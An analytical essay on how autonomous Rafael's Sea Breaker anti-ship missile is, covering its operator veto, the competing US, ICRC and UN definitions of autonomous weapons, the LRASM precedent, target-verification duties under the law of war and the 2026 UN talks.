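A recognition error matters less if a person can catch it in time. People control a Sea Breaker attack at two points. Before launch, they set "predefined attack plans", as Rafael called them in its announcement of the missile, carried in Globes' *Rafael unveils Sea Breaker AI missile with 300 km range*. During the flight, an operator can intervene over the datalink. A company source told Lappin that the operator can stop the attack, change the target or abort the mission.

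The source introduced that list by saying, "In the end it's an autonomous missile." Eli, the head of Rafael's naval missile business, called it "complete autonomous". Neither man defined "autonomous", which could mean that the missile flies and homes in without help, as many missiles do, or that it can also choose what to hit.

Rafael was a little clearer about Ice Breaker. Middle East Forum's *Israel’s Rafael Unveils Once-Secret Ice Breaker Missile* reports that the missile can work autonomously or in a man-in-the-loop mode. A Rafael official added that it has a datalink and man-in-the-loop abilities "even though it is autonomous". This suggests that the missile can complete an attack alone and that the operator is optional. The same is probably true of Sea Breaker, since the two missiles are nearly identical.

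### Approving a strike and stopping one

If the operator doesn't act because they are distracted, unsure or cut off, a strike that needs their approval won't happen, but one they can only veto will go ahead.

The operator powers Rafael's source listed amount to a veto and the ability to redirect the missile. The company's phrase "real-time man-in-the-loop decision-making" could also include approving targets, and a navy could order its crews to confirm every target. But Rafael has not described a mode in which the missile needs the operator's approval to attack.

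A veto is useful only if the operator has enough time and information to use it. The missile's view of a ship is detailed only at close range, so an operator who notices that a supposed gunboat is a trawler may have only a few seconds to react. The curve of the earth also blocks a direct radio path between a distant crew and a missile just above the waves, so the link would need a relay. Neither C4ISRNET nor Lappin explains how the link covers the full 300 km.

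None of the detailed reports from Rafael's briefings states what the missile does if the link fails (the reports are by C4ISRNET, Lappin and the Middle East Forum). It might carry on with its last instructions, in which case the operator loses the veto whenever an enemy jams the link, or it might call off the attack. Calling off the attack would make the missile of little use in the heavily jammed areas for which Rafael advertises it, so carrying on seems the more likely default. This is a guess, though, and Rafael may leave the choice to the buyer.

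### Three definitions

Most definitions of an autonomous weapon depend on who selects the target, as Aurel Sari shows in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, quotes the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 of January 2023. The directive defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further operator input. A semi-autonomous system is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

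The US directive explicitly counts a weapon as autonomous if it can select and engage targets without further operator input, even if an operator can override it. Sea Breaker's abort function would therefore not be enough to make the missile semi-autonomous under that policy.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, also defines autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets without human intervention. According to its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a person activates the weapon, and its sensors then trigger the strike when what they detect matches a generalised target profile, such as the infrared signature of a type of vehicle. The user therefore doesn't know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when and where. Autonomous navigation does not meet this description, and neither does "locking on"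 to a target that people have already defined. A weapon can meet it without AI, and the ICRC counts mines as simple autonomous weapons.

The third definition comes from a UN group of government experts that has been negotiating possible rules in Geneva. Its draft of June 2026 covers systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by their operator. According to Sari, a system can still be autonomous under the draft if people chose the set of potential targets or their characteristics. But the draft excludes a system when the people behind the attack determine "the specific target or group of targets to be engaged by the system".

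Sari reports that the group added a first version of that exclusion in March 2026, during a session at which some states worried that the definition would cover existing fire-and-forget and homing missiles. The phrase "group of targets" is still ambiguous. It clearly covers three missile boats that a drone has just filmed, but it might also cover "all missile boats in this bay". According to a UN transcript, Nigeria supported a proposal to put "specific" before "group", which would narrow the exclusion.

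### Three missions

Sea Breaker's simplest mission is an attack on a fixed building. People choose the building and the aim point, and the missile only has to find that point by scene matching. US policy would treat this as semi-autonomous, and neither the ICRC's description nor the June draft covers it. Sari agrees that a weapon sent against a preselected target does not select a target itself, even if it uses sensors to improve its accuracy.

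In the second mission, a navy has been following a particular frigate and launches a missile to sink it. People have again chosen the target, so the missile still does not appear autonomous under any of the three definitions. However, the frigate moves during the flight, and a broad target profile may fit a sister ship equally well.

How much the missile decides then depends on the traffic and the age of the position report. If the sea is empty and the frigate's position was reported recently, the first match is almost certainly the ship the operator chose. If the report is old and several similar ships are nearby, the missile effectively chooses among them. Sari notes that such an attack gradually becomes autonomous selection once the seeker is allowed to accept any member of a class within a search area. The US definition is more lenient because it depends on which targets the weapon is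 "intended" to engage, so a missile that hits the wrong frigate by mistake would remain semi-autonomous.

The third mission is an order to find and attack any missile boat of a given class in an area. People have chosen the class and the area, but the missile picks the individual boat. This closely fits the ICRC's description and is an autonomous attack under the US definition. It is also one under the June draft, unless "group of targets" is read very loosely. Sari's standard example of this kind of weapon is Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries, which circles over an area until it detects a radar signal that matches one in its library, then dives on the source.

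The June draft can place the same missile in different categories because its exclusion depends on what people determined for a particular attack. The US wording is harder to apply attack by attack because it depends on what a weapon "can" do. Taken literally, it makes a missile capable of the third mission autonomous even when its crew fires it at a building.

Rafael's statements clearly support the first mission. They also support the second, since the company advertises attacks on moving ships and "tactical updates" during flight. Support for the third is indirect. Sea Breaker reportedly classifies ships as it approaches them, and the Spice 250 bomb can attack a type of target that the pilot selects. A missile with both abilities could probably hunt for any ship of a given class. But Rafael has not explicitly said that a crew can launch Sea Breaker without a particular ship as its target.

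### The LRASM precedent

A similar argument arose in the United States over the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM), which Lockheed Martin developed with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. DARPA wanted a missile that relied less on GPS and data links. In November 2014, The New York Times described a test off California in which a bomber launched an LRASM that cut contact with its operators about halfway and then chose which of three ships to strike.

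The Pentagon considered the missile semi-autonomous, so it did not need the special senior-level review that Pentagon policy required for many autonomous weapons. The physicist Mark Gubrud, a campaigner against autonomous weapons, objected that a missile searching for an enemy fleet was operating outside human control. In his view, a missile that has to work out which of several ships is the "selected" one is itself selecting the target.

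Paul Scharre, who had led the group that drafted the Pentagon's policy, at first said it was fair to ask whether LRASM crossed the line. He later examined the missile for his book *Army of None* (2018) and concluded that it did not, because people chose the ships it attacked. The missile used its autonomy to avoid threats on the way and to find the chosen ship.

Scharre's answer seems right for LRASM as he described it, which corresponds to the second mission. But the test alone could not have shown this, because a missile that picks one ship out of three looks the same to an observer whether it is searching for a ship its crew named or for any ship that fits a description. The observer would also need to know the orders and the target profile, and the details of how LRASM chose were classified. Even a public test of Sea Breaker in a crowded port would leave the same doubt unless Rafael also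 explained what the crew had told the missile to find.

### Who has to verify the target, and when

The law of war requires attackers to check their targets, so it matters who makes the final choice. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, obliges those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. Israel has not joined the protocol, but Sari points out that the duty is also part of customary law, which applies to states outside the treaty.

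Sari argues that targets are selected by gradually narrowing the options rather than in a single choice. In NATO's procedure, political leaders first decide which kinds of target forces may consider. Staff then look for candidates, gather information about them, test the intelligence and check that each one is lawful to attack. They rank those that remain. Just before the strike, someone confirms that the object in view is the approved target.

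An autonomous weapon takes over only the last part of this process. People still choose the category of target, build the profile and set the confidence threshold. So in Sea Breaker's third mission, the navy would specify a class of missile boat, and the missile would select which boat of that class to attack.

Verification also has several parts: gathering information about the target, judging how reliable that information is, deciding whether the target is lawful, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the right one. Sari's summary of his paper, the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), gives the example of mobile rocket launchers. An attacker can know that these are lawful targets without knowing whether the vehicle in front of the sensor is a launcher or an ice-cream van.

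People can finish all these checks before launch if the operator has chosen the individual target, but if the missile chooses it, the last check has to wait until the missile has found something. Sari concludes that nobody can then fully fulfil the duty at activation. The same problem affects the rule against disproportionate harm to civilians, because the likely harm depends on which ship the missile picks and what is near it.

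The ICRC takes nearly the opposite view, that only people can judge whether an attack is lawful and that they cannot delegate this judgement to a machine. Since nobody has to intervene after activation, commanders must satisfy themselves beforehand that any strike the weapon could make, anywhere in its area and for as long as it is active, would be lawful. The ICRC accepts that they can do this, but only with strict limits on the weapon's targets and surroundings.

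Sari doubts that technical tasks can be neatly separated from legal ones, because a machine that compares sensor data with a profile is already doing part of the verification. He also points out that the ICRC itself wants attackers to keep gathering information during an attack, which only the machine can do after activation. And he argues that if people had to finish every legal check before launch, no weapon that chooses its own target could be lawful, a conclusion that the ICRC does not accept.

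The last objection is weaker than it looks, because the ICRC asks commanders to arrange the attack so that any ship the missile could hit would be a lawful target. They do not have to know which ship it will hit. They might manage this in waters with no civilian traffic. The ICRC also thinks warships are easier to judge than most targets, because they are military objectives by nature and usually remain so throughout the missile's flight. A trawler with weapons below deck is much harder to judge, since its status depends on its use.

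The ICRC's approach would rule out the third mission in the crowded port if a trawler could trigger the strike. Sari's could allow it if the missile performed the last check reliably enough, and if the operator could anticipate how the missile would perform it and account for the result afterwards. A navy would need to know the missile's error rates, which Rafael has not published. Under either approach, Rafael's public claims alone would not justify firing into the port.

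Sari suggests that a weapon could also return control to a person for the final check, or break off when it can't handle a situation. Sea Breaker's datalink might allow the first, though he thinks this would slow attacks too much to be worthwhile. The delay may matter less for Sea Breaker than for weapons that shoot down incoming missiles, because ships move slowly and the flight takes many minutes. Breaking off would be safer for the trawlers, but a missile that turned away whenever civilian boats were close to its target would be of little use in a port.

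### Would better recognition spare civilians?

A Rafael source told Lappin that Sea Breaker's precision makes it ideal for avoiding collateral damage. C4ISRNET's report on the unveiling noted that wars increasingly take place near civilians. Neither that report nor Lappin's includes test results.

The general argument behind the claim is still serious, because older radar-guided missiles are poor at telling ships apart. In December 1988, an American Harpoon missile fired in an exercise near Hawaii locked on to an Indian merchant ship that had strayed into the range. The missile carried no live warhead, but it killed a sailor. Software that could recognise a merchant ship, even imperfectly, might have prevented the death. A fair test for Sea Breaker is therefore whether it would hit fewer civilians than the weapon a navy would otherwise use.

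The ICRC's reply is about autonomous weapons in general, not Sea Breaker. The ICRC argues that they are less reliable in war than in peacetime because enemies try to deceive them and the surroundings are unpredictable. It also argues that deciding what is a lawful target takes judgement about context. A profile of a ship's shape and heat cannot capture a change in circumstances, such as a crew trying to surrender.

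Better recognition could also change where navies are willing to fire. A commander with an older missile might not attack a gunboat moored among trawlers. If Sea Breaker makes such attacks seem acceptable, more civilians could be killed overall even if each attack is less risky. This concern is realistic because both Lappin and C4ISRNET use crowded waters to illustrate the missile's advantages.

A missile could use recognition software to reject trawlers and still need an operator's approval before it hit anything. The argument that autonomy protects civilians is strongest when the operator cannot give that approval, for instance because an enemy has jammed the link, though a navy could still decide not to attack in that case.

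### The UN talks

The experts' draft has no legal force. The December version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), opens with the understanding that no part of the text has consensus until the whole text does. The 128 member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, who met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026, were responsible for deciding what to do next.

Around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon. Israel, the United States and Russia opposed this, according to *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The meeting ended with a pledge to develop rules within two years, but left open whether they would be binding. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report in Arab News, also describes a softened agreement to continue discussions for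 two years.

The wording became weaker over the final night. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes a text at about 2 a.m. that would have had states "negotiate" an instrument including prohibitions and restrictions. By 3:30 the text no longer included them, and "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate". States must also agree on the instrument by consensus, so any one of them can block it.

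Løvold favours a treaty, and he blames Russia and the United States without mentioning Israel. The Reuters report does not explain Israel's reasons, and it supports the conclusion that Israel opposed binding rules, but not that Israel led the resistance. Regulation has much wider support outside the Geneva talks, in forums where no state has a veto. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports the result of a vote in the UN General Assembly, whose resolutions do not bind states.

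No international agreement sets a specific limit on Sea Breaker's autonomy. The US directive applies only to American forces, so it would matter if the Pentagon bought Bullseye, the planned American version. Any other buyer would have to follow the law of war but could decide for itself whether an operator must approve each strike.
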